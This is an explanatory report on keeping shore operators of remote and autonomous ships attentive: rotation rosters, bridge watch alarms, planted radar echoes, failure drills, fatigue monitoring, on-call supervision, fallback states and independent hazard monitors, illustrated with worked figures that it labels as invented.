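The Dutch infrastructure agency Rijkswaterstaat commissioned a risk study for inland waterways from the research institute MARIN. In *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, Schipper and Hijdra (2025) identified 11 main areas of risk, but they assumed that operators would be fit for duty and free of fatigue, so the study cannot help in setting a shift limit. Two of the risks concern the exchange of information and control between people: an inadequate briefing, and a failed transfer between the wheelhouse and the shore.

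Schipper and Hijdra concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse until the vessel has a reliable fallback for a lost data connection, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. This precaution makes sense, but the person in the wheelhouse has even less to do than the operator steering from shore, so their time spent monitoring needs limits too.

### Three people, six ships and twelve hours

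With shorter spells, operators exchange ships more often. Mariners call this a handover, but "changeover" avoids confusion with an automated system passing control to a person. Operators can forget to pass on information at each changeover, so a centre has to weigh that risk against the benefit of fresher attention.

Suppose Ana, Ben and a relief operator, Chloe, look after six ships from 08:00 to 20:00. Two of them sit at desks with three ships each while the third rests. Ana and Ben start. At 08:30 Chloe takes over Ben's desk, at 09:00 Ben takes over Ana's, and at 09:30 Ana takes over Chloe's. If they continue this way, each person watches for an hour and then has half an hour off, apart from a shorter spell for Ben at the start. Everyone spends about eight of the twelve hours watching.

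The roster needs 23 changeovers during the shift, and two more at 20:00 when the next team takes both desks. A screen can show the position of a ship, but it may not show what the operator was thinking about it. For each ship, Ana might need to pass on:

- a faint echo that she took for clutter but meant to check again
- the reason for the ship's last change of course
- a bearing temperature that is rising but still below its alarm threshold
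- a call she promised to make to a traffic centre.

With three ships, operators must pass on 12 details at each changeover, or 276 over the 23 changeovers in the shift. If they pass on each detail 98% of the time, they will lose five or six, most of which will not matter, but one could be about the fishing boat.

The table compares this roster with shorter and longer spells. It assumes that detection falls steadily from 85% to 75% over the first half hour, as in the mildest of the three curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce, then stays at 75%. It also assumes every break restores detection completely, which is optimistic for a ten-minute break. The relieving operator comes back five minutes early for a briefing. The last column shows the chance that a detail Ana noticed just after 08:00 is lost before 20:00 if operators pass it on only by word of mouth.

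| Spell and break | Changeovers, including 20:00 | Rest left after the briefing | Average detection | Early detail lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 minutes | 73 | 5 minutes | 81.7% | 51% |
| 1 hour and 30 minutes | 25 | 25 minutes | 77.5% | 20% |
| 2 hours and 1 hour | 13 | 55 minutes | 76.3% | 10% |
| 4 hours and 2 hours | 7 | 1 hour 55 minutes | 75.6% | 4% |

Cutting a spell from four hours to one raises average detection by only about two percentage points, because most of the decline happens in the first half hour. A 20-minute spell would keep detection higher, but operators would spend half of every break being briefed. They also couldn't finish a round of their ships, since three ships take half an hour at the ten minutes per ship that MUNIN planned.

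A shared written log would reduce the drawback of short spells. If it raised the chance of passing on each detail to 99.8%, the loss over the day would fall from 51% to about 7% with 20-minute spells, and from 20% to about 2% with hour-long ones. These percentages are invented, and a centre would have to measure its own. The log would also have to record doubts as well as facts. On the Royal Majesty, the chief officer handed over the watch without saying that he had never identified the buoy by eye.

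Rotation has other effects that the table doesn't show. Ana moves to the other desk after her first break and does not see her original ships again until 11:00. She may notice something that Ben has stopped seeing, although nine successive watches on the Royal Majesty overlooked the same small letters. If Chloe instead covered each desk and then gave it back, Ana and Ben would keep their own ships, but every break would need two changeovers, and Chloe would need breaks too.

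The riskiest moment may be 20:00, when everyone who has been following the ships leaves at once. Overlapping the teams would help, as would staggering the three people's start times by four hours so that only one of them was ever new. But staggering would mean that some people started at midnight or 04:00 and lost sleep.

Spells of about an hour, with a good log, seem a reasonable starting point for a daytime watch, though no experiment with ship operators has tested them. The case for longer breaks is stronger at night, because an hour off leaves time for a short nap and for the grogginess to wear off before the operator takes responsibility for three ships again.

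## Can added tasks keep an operator attentive?

Rotation gives an operator regular rests, but she still spends each hour-long spell at the desk watching green flags. A centre could fill some of that hour with an *engagement task*, meant to keep a monitoring operator active and informed. These tasks differ mainly in what they demand. She only has to be awake and at her desk to press a button on request. She has to be looking for echoes to report an artificial radar echo, and she has to understand the traffic to predict the ship's next move. A crossword takes effort but doesn't keep her informed about the ship.

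An added task can keep an operator busy without making her more likely to notice a fishing boat. Theories of the vigilance decrement also differ on whether extra work should help, so each kind of task needs its own evidence.

### The bridge watch alarm

Crewed ships already carry the least demanding kind of check, a timer that the officer on watch has to keep resetting. This is the alarm that the Solong's master sailed without and that the NCL Salten's captain left switched off. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) set out the sequence:

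1. The system stays dormant for a period of 3 to 12 minutes, which only the master can change.
2. A light flashes on the bridge.
3. If nobody responds within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge.
4. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds wherever the master or backup officer is, loudly enough to wake them.
5. After a further 90 seconds, an alarm calls other crew members who could take action. Larger ships can extend this delay to three minutes, so that the master has time to reach the bridge.

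A single action cancels everything and starts a new dormant period. The reset buttons must be in places with a proper view out, and holding one down does not extend the period.

A shorter dormant period alerts the master sooner if the officer stops responding, but it requires the officer to press the reset button more often. With a 12-minute setting, the master hears the alarm 12.5 minutes after the last reset, by which time a ship at 16 knots has covered 3.3 nautical miles. A three-minute setting reduces the distance to 0.9 nautical miles, but an officer who waits for the light each time has to press the button about 80 times in a four-hour watch instead of 20.

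The 2002 standards also include an automatic mode that switches the alarm on and off with the autopilot. Lloyd's Register reports that IMO later advised ships not to use it, after concluding that the mode was unusable on ships that comply with SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. A draft revision of the technical standard, IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), still lists the mode.

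IMO describes the system as monitoring the officer's awareness, but pressing the button shows only that someone is present. The Royal Majesty's officers were awake and working, and would have passed every check. IMO also allows other bridge equipment to reset the timer if it can register "physical activity and mental alertness". But an operator ashore would also reset it by clicking through her panels without reading them.

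Prompts may also do little to keep operators attentive between prompts. Participants in Thornburg's reactor simulation were distracted for much of the wait despite regular questions, though they might have been more distracted without the questions.

The alarm is still worth having ashore because it detects sleep or sudden illness cheaply. Its second stage could sound at the next desk, where a colleague would be seconds away. The alarm would be most useful at night or whenever an operator is alone.

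### Planted signals

An artificial signal tests whether the operator is looking for the right thing and lets the centre tell her how well she is doing. It should also make her more willing to report signals, since people report fewer when they expect few.

*Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) reviews the early trials. In Wilkinson (1964), people spent an hour telling half-second tones from slightly shorter ones. When Wilkinson added 40 artificial signals, people detected more of the real ones. The benefit was greater when the artificial signals sounded different from the real ones, and feedback also helped. But people also gave more false alarms, so at least part of the gain came from a greater readiness to report.

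That trade may be acceptable at sea. The observer in the earlier example became more cautious during a watch, so her hits fell from 90% to 80% and her false alarms from 5% to 2%. If planted echoes restored her original criterion, she would catch half of the boats she had been missing. With 200 clutter echoes in a watch, she would also report about ten of them instead of four. Those six extra reports are a minor burden if each one means a second look at the radar, but a more serious one if each slows a ship.

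Budin (1965) found that a few artificial signals helped keep performance stable, while many made the decline worse. Baker and O'Hanlon (1968) found no overall benefit from occasionally showing people a reference display. In her own experiment, Reece kept the rate of real signals constant and made artificial ones more frequent as the session went on. People's criteria for reporting a signal then stayed stable, and the decline disappeared.

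Airports have for years used threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs into a small share of the images of passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4%. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener has to inspect the same bag again without it.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item.

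The scores are therefore relevant to real threats. The study does not show that planting images makes screeners more vigilant, because every screener received them. It also could not measure false alarms, because the system recorded only the total number of bags rejected, many of which were rejected for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid.

Screeners detected planted images more often than real items, so a screener who finds 90% of planted weapons won't necessarily find 90% of real ones. One likely reason is that some planted images look artificial, a problem that Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger address in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Buser and colleagues report that screeners at one airport considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. A shore operator might likewise learn to recognise simulated fishing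 boats but remain poor at spotting real ones.

Planted signals can also change what people believe about real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image. On a ship watch, planted signals would outnumber real ones by much more. At the rate assumed earlier, one event per 2,000 ship-hours, an operator with three ships would meet a real hazard in about one four-hour watch in 167. With two planted echoes per watch, she would see more than 300 of them for every real hazard, and could reasonably come to treat any suspicious echo as a test. A centre could partly address this with covert tests, such as hiring a small boat without a transponder to approach one of its ships at a safe distance, but these would cost far too much to run often.

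### Handing back part of the job

Another approach is to have the operator take over the automated task for a few minutes. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three half-hour sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, every group was poor at noticing when the routine failed.

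One group then took over engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had fallen short of a set standard took over. Both groups afterwards detected significantly more automation failures than people whose engine monitoring stayed automated throughout. Only about 40 minutes of the experiment remained, so the result does not show how long the benefit lasts.

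Participants in this experiment took back a monitoring task. For a shore operator, the closest equivalent is to hide the ship's labels for its radar contacts for ten minutes and have her classify each contact herself, while the ship keeps navigating by its own classifications. This is much safer than steering a distant ship by hand for practice, and it avoids most of the drawbacks of switching control. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) gives those drawbacks as a reason why alternating between manual and automatic control is a problematic long-term strategy.

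A centre would find it harder to return the task only to operators who are performing poorly, because it would have to judge them by how they respond to failures introduced as a test.

### Planning and predicting

Officers on crewed ships plan a passage before they sail it. *Autonomous ships and the operator's role in a Shore Control Centre*, a student thesis at Chalmers (Barthelsson and Sagefjord, 2017), proposes giving this work to the operator ashore, along with a system that challenges her during the watch. Someone who has chosen the route knows where the ship should turn and where traffic is likely, so she can compare the screen with what she expects. The idea also fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that people who kept more control over decisions lost less awareness when the automation failed.

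However, planning can distract from the watch, as paperwork did on the Hafnia Nile. An operator would do better to plan the next day's passage while someone else is watching her ships.

Prediction tasks are shorter and keep the operator looking at the display. Before seeing what the ship plans to do, she could write down which vessel will pass closest, at what distance, and how the ship will respond. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2021) sketches a display that would suit this. It shows the ship's preferred manoeuvre alongside the alternatives and uses colour to mark those that would break the collision rules. A control centre could hide this information until she had answered. Porathe describes the design as desk research, done without interviews or user trials.

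Some laboratory evidence supports making people judge what they see. Reece cites an experiment by Adams and colleagues (1961) in which people performed better when they had to sort each signal into one of four categories than when they only had to report it.

The questions must be chosen carefully, because an empty ocean makes them too easy. If a ship holds its course in 19 out of 20 half-hours, an operator who always answers "no change" will be right 95% of the time without looking. When there is no traffic, it would be better to ask about something that varies, such as what the temperature of a bearing will be in an hour.

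### Practice with failures

Warning operators that automation can fail is much less effective than letting them see it fail. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. A computer aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail, and for half of them it did, missing two of the ten faults during training.

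The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of those who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked the missed fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. The second group also checked the system more often while everything appeared normal, making about 19 requests for information a minute compared with 14.

When the aid missed another fault, similar shares of the two groups overlooked it (22% and 18%). The first group had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the second had from the training. A shore operator's first real failure could be a collision, so it makes sense to let her experience failures in training first.

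The effect of the training was limited, though. Near the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the students followed it, with similar proportions in both groups. They included some who had looked at all the information needed to see that it was wrong. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse. Students who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not check more while the aid reported no fault. A centre would therefore need separate drills for a boat the ship fails to flag, a boat it mistakes for something else, and an alarm followed by a poor manoeuvre.

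Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic about training. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a faulty aid or to miss what it misses. Both findings can be true if training reduces these errors without eliminating them. But Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the day of the training, and an operator may need the lesson a year later. Recordings of the fleet's own failures would make good refresher material, particularly if the recording stops before the outcome and the operator has to say what is wrong.

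### Music, puzzles and more ships

Tasks and stimulation unrelated to the ship can only help indirectly, by keeping the operator alert. Background sound has the best support. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which music increased detection in a visual task, especially under harder conditions. In a study by McGrath (1963) that Reece reviews, people watching a display did better with varied background sounds than with constant noise.

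Added stimulation does not always help. Bakan and Manley (1963) found that people listening for signals did better blindfolded. Al-Shargie and colleagues doubt that video games are a practical way to stay vigilant, because the games may distract from the job. In Thornburg's simulation, fewer people cleared the alarm when they had phones and books. A reasonable rule is that an unrelated activity should leave the operator's eyes free and be something she can drop at once. Quiet music or a chat with a colleague can meet that rule, but a novel does not because she has to look at it.

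Giving an operator more ships does little to relieve boredom when all the ships are quiet, though managers may prefer this remedy because it also saves money. Suppose that each ship needs ten minutes of attention at random times, once in 20 hours on open sea and once in two hours in busy water. The table shows a four-hour watch.

| Conditions | Calls for attention | Minutes of work | Chance that a call overlaps another |
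|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea, three ships | 0.6 | 6 | 3% |
| Open sea, six ships | 1.2 | 12 | 8% |
| Busy water, three ships | 6 | 60 | 28% |
| Busy water, six ships | 12 | 120 | 57% |

Adding three ships gives the operator six more minutes of work in four hours on open sea, but in busy water it makes more than half of all calls compete with another. Complacency tends to appear when tasks compete in this way. People in the ferry simulator did worse with three ferries than with one, though traffic was also heavier with three.

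### Monitoring the operator

A centre could add tasks only when an operator shows signs of needing help. Cameras can follow her eyelids and gaze, and wearable sensors can record her heart activity. In *A predictive decision-support framework for monitoring navigator functional states using psychophysiological modeling*, Kucherenko (2026) tries to predict fatigue and stress using data from navigators in a simulator and aboard ships. The centre could also use the output to decide when to move work between the operator and the automation. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared heart rate with task performance as triggers for moving work in this way.

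Drowsiness is uncommon in a rested operator, so even a fairly accurate monitor will raise mostly false alerts. Suppose a monitor matched the best accuracy that Sebastiani and colleagues reached with controllers, identifying 84% of drowsy periods and 84% of alert ones. If it checked every five minutes, it would make 48 checks in a four-hour watch. If the operator was drowsy for 2% of the watch, it would raise an average of 7.5 false alerts and 0.8 correct ones, so about nine alerts in ten would be false. Requiring two alerts in a row would reduce the false ones to about 1.2 per watch if errors were independent, but a monitor that errs once because of someone's glasses will probably err again five minutes later.

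Gaze and heart rate can also miss the problem altogether, as the gorilla experiment and Li's evening sessions showed.

Monitoring for drowsiness by camera also intrudes on privacy. The camera has to film the operator's face for the whole watch, so it can also record her conversations, absences and signs of illness. Managers may want to use the data for other purposes. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for how they respond to planted images. Operators who expect similar treatment have a reason to hide tiredness when they should decline a watch. A centre could limit the harm by processing the video at the desk, deleting it immediately and sending the alert only to a colleague, who would ask the operator how she was. This takes so little effort that the centre could tolerate many false alerts.

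### What has reached ship operators

Of these measures, only the number of ships appears to have been tested directly on people acting as shore operators. For the rest, a centre has to extrapolate from other research.

| Measure | Where people have used or tested it | Position for shore operators |
|---|---|---|
| Watch alarm | Bridges of crewed ships | Could be transferred, but does not test understanding |
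| Planted signals | Laboratories and airport X-ray screening | Proposal |
| Temporary return of a monitoring task | Flight simulation | Proposal |
| Passage planning | Routine on crewed ships | Proposal |
| Scheduled predictions | No direct trial; some support from laboratory sorting tasks | Proposal |
| Failure drills | Engineering students in a spacecraft simulation | Proposal |
| Background music | Laboratories and factories | Proposal |
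| More vessels per operator | Ferry simulator, with navigators and gamers | Tested; performance was worse with three than with one |
| Monitoring of fatigue | Navigators in a simulator and aboard ships | Proposal |

### An invented four-hour watch

Ana, from the three-person roster described earlier, is on duty from 08:00 to 12:00. She monitors three ships at a time and takes her usual breaks at 09:00 and 10:30, which leaves three hours of monitoring. No ship has a problem all morning. Her tasks might run as follows.

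| Time | Task |
|---|---|
| 07:45 | Ten-minute drill on a recorded failure, before she is responsible for any ship |
| 08:10 | Predict the closest approach of any vessel in the next hour, then compare with the ship's forecast |
| 08:37 | Planted echo, at a time she does not know |
| 09:40 | Predict the next course change for a ship at the second desk |
| 10:00 | Classify one ship's radar contacts for ten minutes with its labels hidden |
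| 11:05 | Predict a bearing temperature at noon |
| 11:22 | Second planted echo |

If each prediction takes three minutes and each planted echo takes one, the tasks take up 21 of the operator's 180 minutes at the desk. She does no tasks during her breaks, which is consistent with Helton and Russell's finding in favour of complete rest.

A watch alarm runs in the background with a dormant period of six minutes. Answering a task or sending a command to a ship resets it, but moving the mouse does not. If Ana does nothing, Ben or Chloe hears an alarm after six and a half minutes, and the supervisor hears one after eight.

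The tasks need strict rules so that they never compete with a real event for Ana's attention. A yellow or red flag, or a vessel within a set distance, postpones all of them. The planted echoes appear only on Ana's screen, and the software has to intercept any command she gives in response before it reaches the ship. Once she reports an echo, it vanishes and she checks the same patch of sea again, because a real boat could be there too.

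The centre should be slow to judge Ana by her results. At two echoes every four hours, she would see six in a twelve-hour shift. Buser and colleagues found that comparing screeners with a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication, took an average of 125 planted X-ray images. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a score has consequences for the individual, took 481. If the same numbers applied to radar echoes, Ana would need 21 shifts to reach the first standard and about 80, or half a year's work, to reach the second.

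Ana may also become very good at the tasks without getting any better at watching ships. To test this, the centre could run the tasks in some weeks and not in others, and hire a boat to approach a ship in both kinds of week. A few tests per operator would be too few to reveal much about Ana, but pooling the results across all staff could show whether the tasks were worth their 21 minutes.

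## Can operators be called only when needed instead of watching all the time?

Breaks, rotation and engagement tasks are all meant to help operators watch better. The alternative is for the ship to monitor itself, call an operator when it nears the limits of what it can handle, and put itself in a safe state if nobody answers. An operator who is not watching cannot suffer a vigilance decrement, and between calls she can rest, plan the next day's passage or practise in a simulator.

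The best argument for on-call supervision is that ships will need most of the equipment for it anyway. In a 2021 Hansa article introducing SFI AutoShip, an eight-year Norwegian research centre that started that year, Porathe pointed out that a ship may call for help when every operator is busy, or just as the communication link fails. He concluded that designers should always assume the control room could be empty. Porathe was describing what the ship must be able to do and did not propose sending operators home. But if a ship can cope with an empty control room, there is less reason to make someone watch it constantly while its indicators show no problems.

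The SEAMLESS project has developed displays that partly replace continuous watching with alerts. According to Krogness, operators normally see only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts them and the screens switch to a full view, like the one operators now have of Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed survey vessel. If several ships have problems at once, another crew ashore takes over responsibility. The project partners demonstrated fleet supervision in the Oslofjord in late May 2026. Krogness relies on the partners' own account, which includes no response times or error rates.

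### One alert, from detection to manoeuvre

Suppose the bulk carrier in the South Atlantic meets a vessel on its port side that should give way but holds its course. The ship's system first has to detect that something is wrong. IMO's code expects each system to detect whether it is within its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it can work as intended.

If operators are called only when needed, the system has to call them early enough to respond. Porathe proposes *operator readiness levels*, which set a maximum response time for each part of an operator's shift. If the operator is at their desk, the system can wait until another vessel's intentions are clearer. If the operator is in the break room, it has to call sooner, so more of its calls will prove unnecessary.

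At her desk, Ana finds Porathe's alert display. An orange border means a warning, so she does not have to act. An icon shows the other vessel from the angle someone on the bridge would see. The display also shows the weather, whether it is light or dark, and the system's analysis, such as which collision rule applies.

The operator can let the proposed manoeuvre go ahead, click on an alternative or, as a last resort, take manual control. She may have information the system lacks, for instance because the other vessel's crew has explained its plans by radio. If she does nothing, the ship carries out the proposed manoeuvre when the countdown ends. Porathe insists that the automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator.

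He also acknowledges that the display depends on the system having interpreted the situation correctly. If the system has misinterpreted it, an operator who has just arrived has no understanding of her own to check the display against.

The invented times below show how much depends on where Ana is when the call comes.

| Step | At her desk, busy with another ship | In the break room | Asleep in the building |
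|---|---|---|---|
| System detects the problem and raises the alert | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Ana notices the call | 5 s | 15 s | 1 min |
| She reaches the right display | 5 s | 1 min | 3 min |
| She understands the situation | 1 min 30 s | 2 min | 5 min |
| She decides | 30 s | 30 s | 1 min |
| The ship receives the order and starts to turn | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 15 s | 11 min 30 s |

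### What captains remember about being called

The closest figures for ocean-going ships come from a survey of experts, not measurements. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. They reasoned that, to the captain, the ship runs by itself until the officer calls.

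On average, the captains thought they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. Some gave times as long as 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. More experienced captains did not report faster responses.

The surveyed captains recalled having an average of 10.3 minutes in their most recent emergency and needing 3.2 of them to take control. In their most stressful emergency, they recalled having 8.1 minutes and needing 3.1, which left about five minutes for everything else.

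In the invented example, Ana takes 3 minutes 15 seconds to notice the call, arrive from the break room and understand the situation, which is close to the captains' average. All the steps after the alert take her 4 minutes 45 seconds, so she would finish within 8.1 minutes. If she had been asleep, the steps would take 11 minutes, which is too long.

However, an average can hide dangerous cases. If nine calls allow 8.8 minutes and a tenth allows only 1.8, the average is 8.1, but a captain who needs 3.1 minutes will be late for the tenth. The captains were also relying on memory, and only 37 of them answered every question.

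More importantly, these captains had an officer on watch who noticed the problem, decided to call and briefed them. They rated the officer's handover as effective in 27 of the 37 most stressful cases, but the bridge's alarms and messages as effective in only 18 and ineffective in 11. An operator alerted only by the ship's system would have no colleague to brief her. Her shorter walk would save time, but she might lose it again trying to understand the display.

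*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experimental results from smaller, highly automated inland vessels, where operators can need more than 20 seconds to take over even in simplified scenarios. Porathe expects engineers and human factors specialists to argue over whether an operator should have six seconds or six minutes. The evidence so far favours planning for minutes, especially if the operator may be away from the desk.

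### Safe states at sea

If no operator answers a call, the ship needs a safe way to wait. IMO's code defines a *fallback state* as a predefined state that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its *operational envelope*, the capabilities and limits of the ship as a whole. If one system fails but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the code calls this a *degraded state*. Designers may define several fallback states, and they should be able to test how the ship enters and leaves each one.

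Stopping or anchoring is not always safe. An anchor cannot reach the bottom in mid-ocean, and a stopped ship may drift ashore in a storm, as the Viking Sky nearly did. A fallback state therefore has to suit the ship's location and the weather.

The Viking Sky case also shows how hard it is to decide when to call an operator. Between five and nine that morning, the generators registered 18 low-oil alarms, each of which cleared within seconds. A system that ignored self-clearing alarms would have called nobody, while one that called every time would have disturbed an on-call operator 18 times in four hours and probably taught her that the calls did not matter. A better rule would have been to call her once about the pattern, while the ship was still far from the exposed waters it reached that afternoon.

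The next alarm came at 13:37, and the first generator shut down eight minutes later, at 13:45. That is close to the average that captains recalled for their most stressful emergencies. An operator could have used Porathe's proposed "Defer engine shutdown" option if she had understood the situation in three minutes, but not if she had needed nine.

Christensen and colleagues are developing a more flexible fallback for small vessels. Their software draws up to 15 numbered paths over open water on the camera image, and an AI model that interprets images chooses one or keeps the vessel where it is. The operator can override the model with a joystick at any time. The researchers aim to handle hazards that must be interpreted correctly, such as a flag that marks divers in the water.

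The best version of the model chose an action that people judged acceptable in 68% of 40 harbour scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position. With so few scenes, the true difference could be much smaller. The model chose an unacceptable action in about a third of the scenes, which is too often for a last line of defence.

In five runs on the water, the model took about 30 seconds to respond. The researchers simulated fallback manoeuvres at one knot, a speed at which a vessel covers about 15 metres in that time. A ship at 16 knots covers nearly 250 metres. The researchers raised the alert by hand, so the runs tested the response to an alert but not hazard detection.

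If the link fails, the operator also loses track of the ship while it operates on its own. In the *Hansa* article, Porathe suggests running a copy of the ship's software ashore to predict what the ship will do. Land stations could supply the positions of nearby vessels. The prediction would gradually diverge from reality, so the system would block any commands the operator based on it. This approach would work better near the coast than in the South Atlantic, where no land station is within range.

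A centre also needs enough people for simultaneous calls. Suppose each of 30 ships calls once every 100 hours and a call takes 20 minutes. If the calls are independent, about 9% will arrive while another is in progress, and a second operator could handle nearly all of them. But a storm or satellite failure could make many ships call within minutes. The ships would then have to stay safe unaided for much longer than an operator's usual response time.

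### Failures that raise no alert

On-call supervision can replace continuous watching only for problems that the ship's system detects. If the system classes a fishing boat as wave clutter, it won't call the operator or enter a fallback state. IMO's code defines an *unsafe state* as operating outside the envelope without having entered a fallback state, when this could directly cause an accident. An operator might notice the boat on radar, but only if they are already watching.

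An autonomous vessel deviates from its planned route when its system detects a hazard, but false information or a fault can cause a deviation that ends in a collision. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project studied whether an operator ashore, with a wider view of the situation, could recognise a hazardous deviation in time. The researchers defined the conditions for monitoring vessels near the coast, checked these in simulations and in the real world, and held shadow trials with maritime practitioners.

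According to the university's summary, the project "demonstrated and validated" how operators can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time. The summary contains no detection rates, response times or false-alarm rates to support this claim. It also lists a concern that operators could be unfairly blamed when automation breaks down, because they have no meaningful influence on the situation. That concern is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators can reliably step in.

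The project also dealt with a kind of error that is relatively easy to detect. When a ship leaves its planned track, a computer ashore can detect the change and call someone. In the fishing boat case, an operator has to notice that a ship has failed to leave its track, even though the ship looks normal on her chart.

The York researchers want more work on letting operators contribute information without taking full control. An operator who recognised the boat could then correct its classification and let the ship plan the manoeuvre, so she would rely less on her fading ship-handling skills. They also want reliable ways to use reports from untrusted sources such as the public. The fishermen who tried to warn the Royal Majesty were such a source.

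### Independent monitors and shared failures

A second automatic system could look for failures that the first one misses, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. It helps only to the extent that the two systems fail for different reasons. IMO's code therefore calls for mainly independent layers of protection, and for designers to consider foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once.

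The Royal Majesty's position alarm failed because the two estimates it compared shared the same inputs. If one of them had come from the independent Loran-C receiver, an alarm with a two-mile threshold would have sounded after about four hours of steady drift at half a knot, some 29 hours before the grounding.

The table shows how many hazards would get past both systems in different cases, assuming the ship's main system misses one hazard in 100. A shared cause, such as fog that blinds a camera both systems use, makes both miss the same hazard.

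| Share of the main system's misses with a shared cause | Monitor misses, when there is no shared cause | Hazards that both systems miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 20 | About 1 in 690 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 920 |
| 1% | 1 in 20 | About 1 in 1,680 |

If 10% of the main system's failures have causes that also make the monitor fail, making the monitor five times as reliable reduces missed hazards by only about a quarter. Reducing that share to 1% instead reduces them by more than half. A centre would therefore do better to buy a mediocre monitor with its own sensors than an excellent one that uses the main system's radar. The share is hard to estimate in advance, however, because some shared causes are discovered only through an accident.

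Christensen and colleagues propose a fast monitor that compares the camera view with earlier experience and raises an alert when something looks unusual. It could detect hazards that radar software has no category for. However, they tested it on only a few examples and have not established how often it would miss hazards or raise false alarms in varied conditions. They also have not tested their system at night or in heavy rain. The larger model that chooses the manoeuvre ran on an outside provider's computers, so a lost connection could disable it just when the operator was also out of reach. They suggest running a smaller model aboard.

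False alerts could make on-call work nearly as demanding as watching. If a monitor raised one false alert per 100 ship-hours, a centre with 100 ships would receive one an hour. At the earlier rate of one real event per 2,000 ship-hours, there would be about 20 false alerts for each real one. The centre could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real hazards.

### Continuous, periodic and on-call supervision

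| Supervision | What the operator has to do | What the ship has to do | When someone notices a problem that raises no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Stay attentive for the whole spell | Show its condition clearly and respond to commands | At any time, if the operator is attentive |
| Periodic | Check every ship thoroughly at set times | Stay safe between checks | At the next check, if the problem is still visible |
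| On-call | Arrive quickly and understand an unfamiliar situation | Detect its own limits, call early and stay safe unaided | Only if a separate monitor or an outsider reports it |

Rules may limit on-call supervision. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that, under the code, everyone responsible for managing a ship's operations should be able to supervise its system, verify its decisions and intervene. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) adds that the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore. An earlier draft, quoted by Christensen and colleagues, required navigation systems to "allow for control to be taken immediately". A system could meet that requirement while the only person able to take control was asleep, so national authorities should also approve a maximum response time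 for that person.

A centre can combine these arrangements. MUNIN's ten-minute visits were already periodic checks, and on-call operators could make similar visits once an hour. If a fishing boat that the ship has misclassified is visible for half an hour before it is too late to turn, an hourly check has a 50% chance of falling within that time. If a fresh operator spots the boat in 85% of those checks, hourly checks alone will catch about 43% of such boats. The table adds a separate monitor and is based on the assumption that people and monitors miss boats independently. It also uses a 75% detection rate for someone who watches continuously, which is the rate after the first half hour in the laboratory curve with the smallest decline.

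| Arrangement | Misclassified boats caught |
|---|---|
| Hourly checks only | 43% |
| Continuous watching only | 75% |
| Hourly checks and a monitor that catches 50% | 71% |
| Hourly checks and a monitor that catches 80% | 89% |
| Continuous watching and a monitor that catches 80% | 95% |

On these figures, on-call operators who make hourly checks do better than people who watch continuously without a monitor, if the monitor catches at least 57% of the boats the main system misses. Continuous watching with the same monitor is still safer, but it has the tedium and staffing costs that on-call supervision avoids. The extra protection matters most where small boats are common, so a centre could have someone watch continuously through a fishing ground and use hourly checks and calls for the empty part of the crossing.

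## How far do the findings apply to people who supervise cars and AI agents?

Drivers of partly automated cars have to watch continuously, which an on-call centre tries to avoid. The car steers and controls its speed, and the driver has to notice any hazard it fails to handle, usually without an alarm. In the terms used for ships, each intervention by the driver is a takeover. Researchers have tested drivers in this role far more often than people monitoring ships, although mostly in simulators.

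### Hazards on a simulated road

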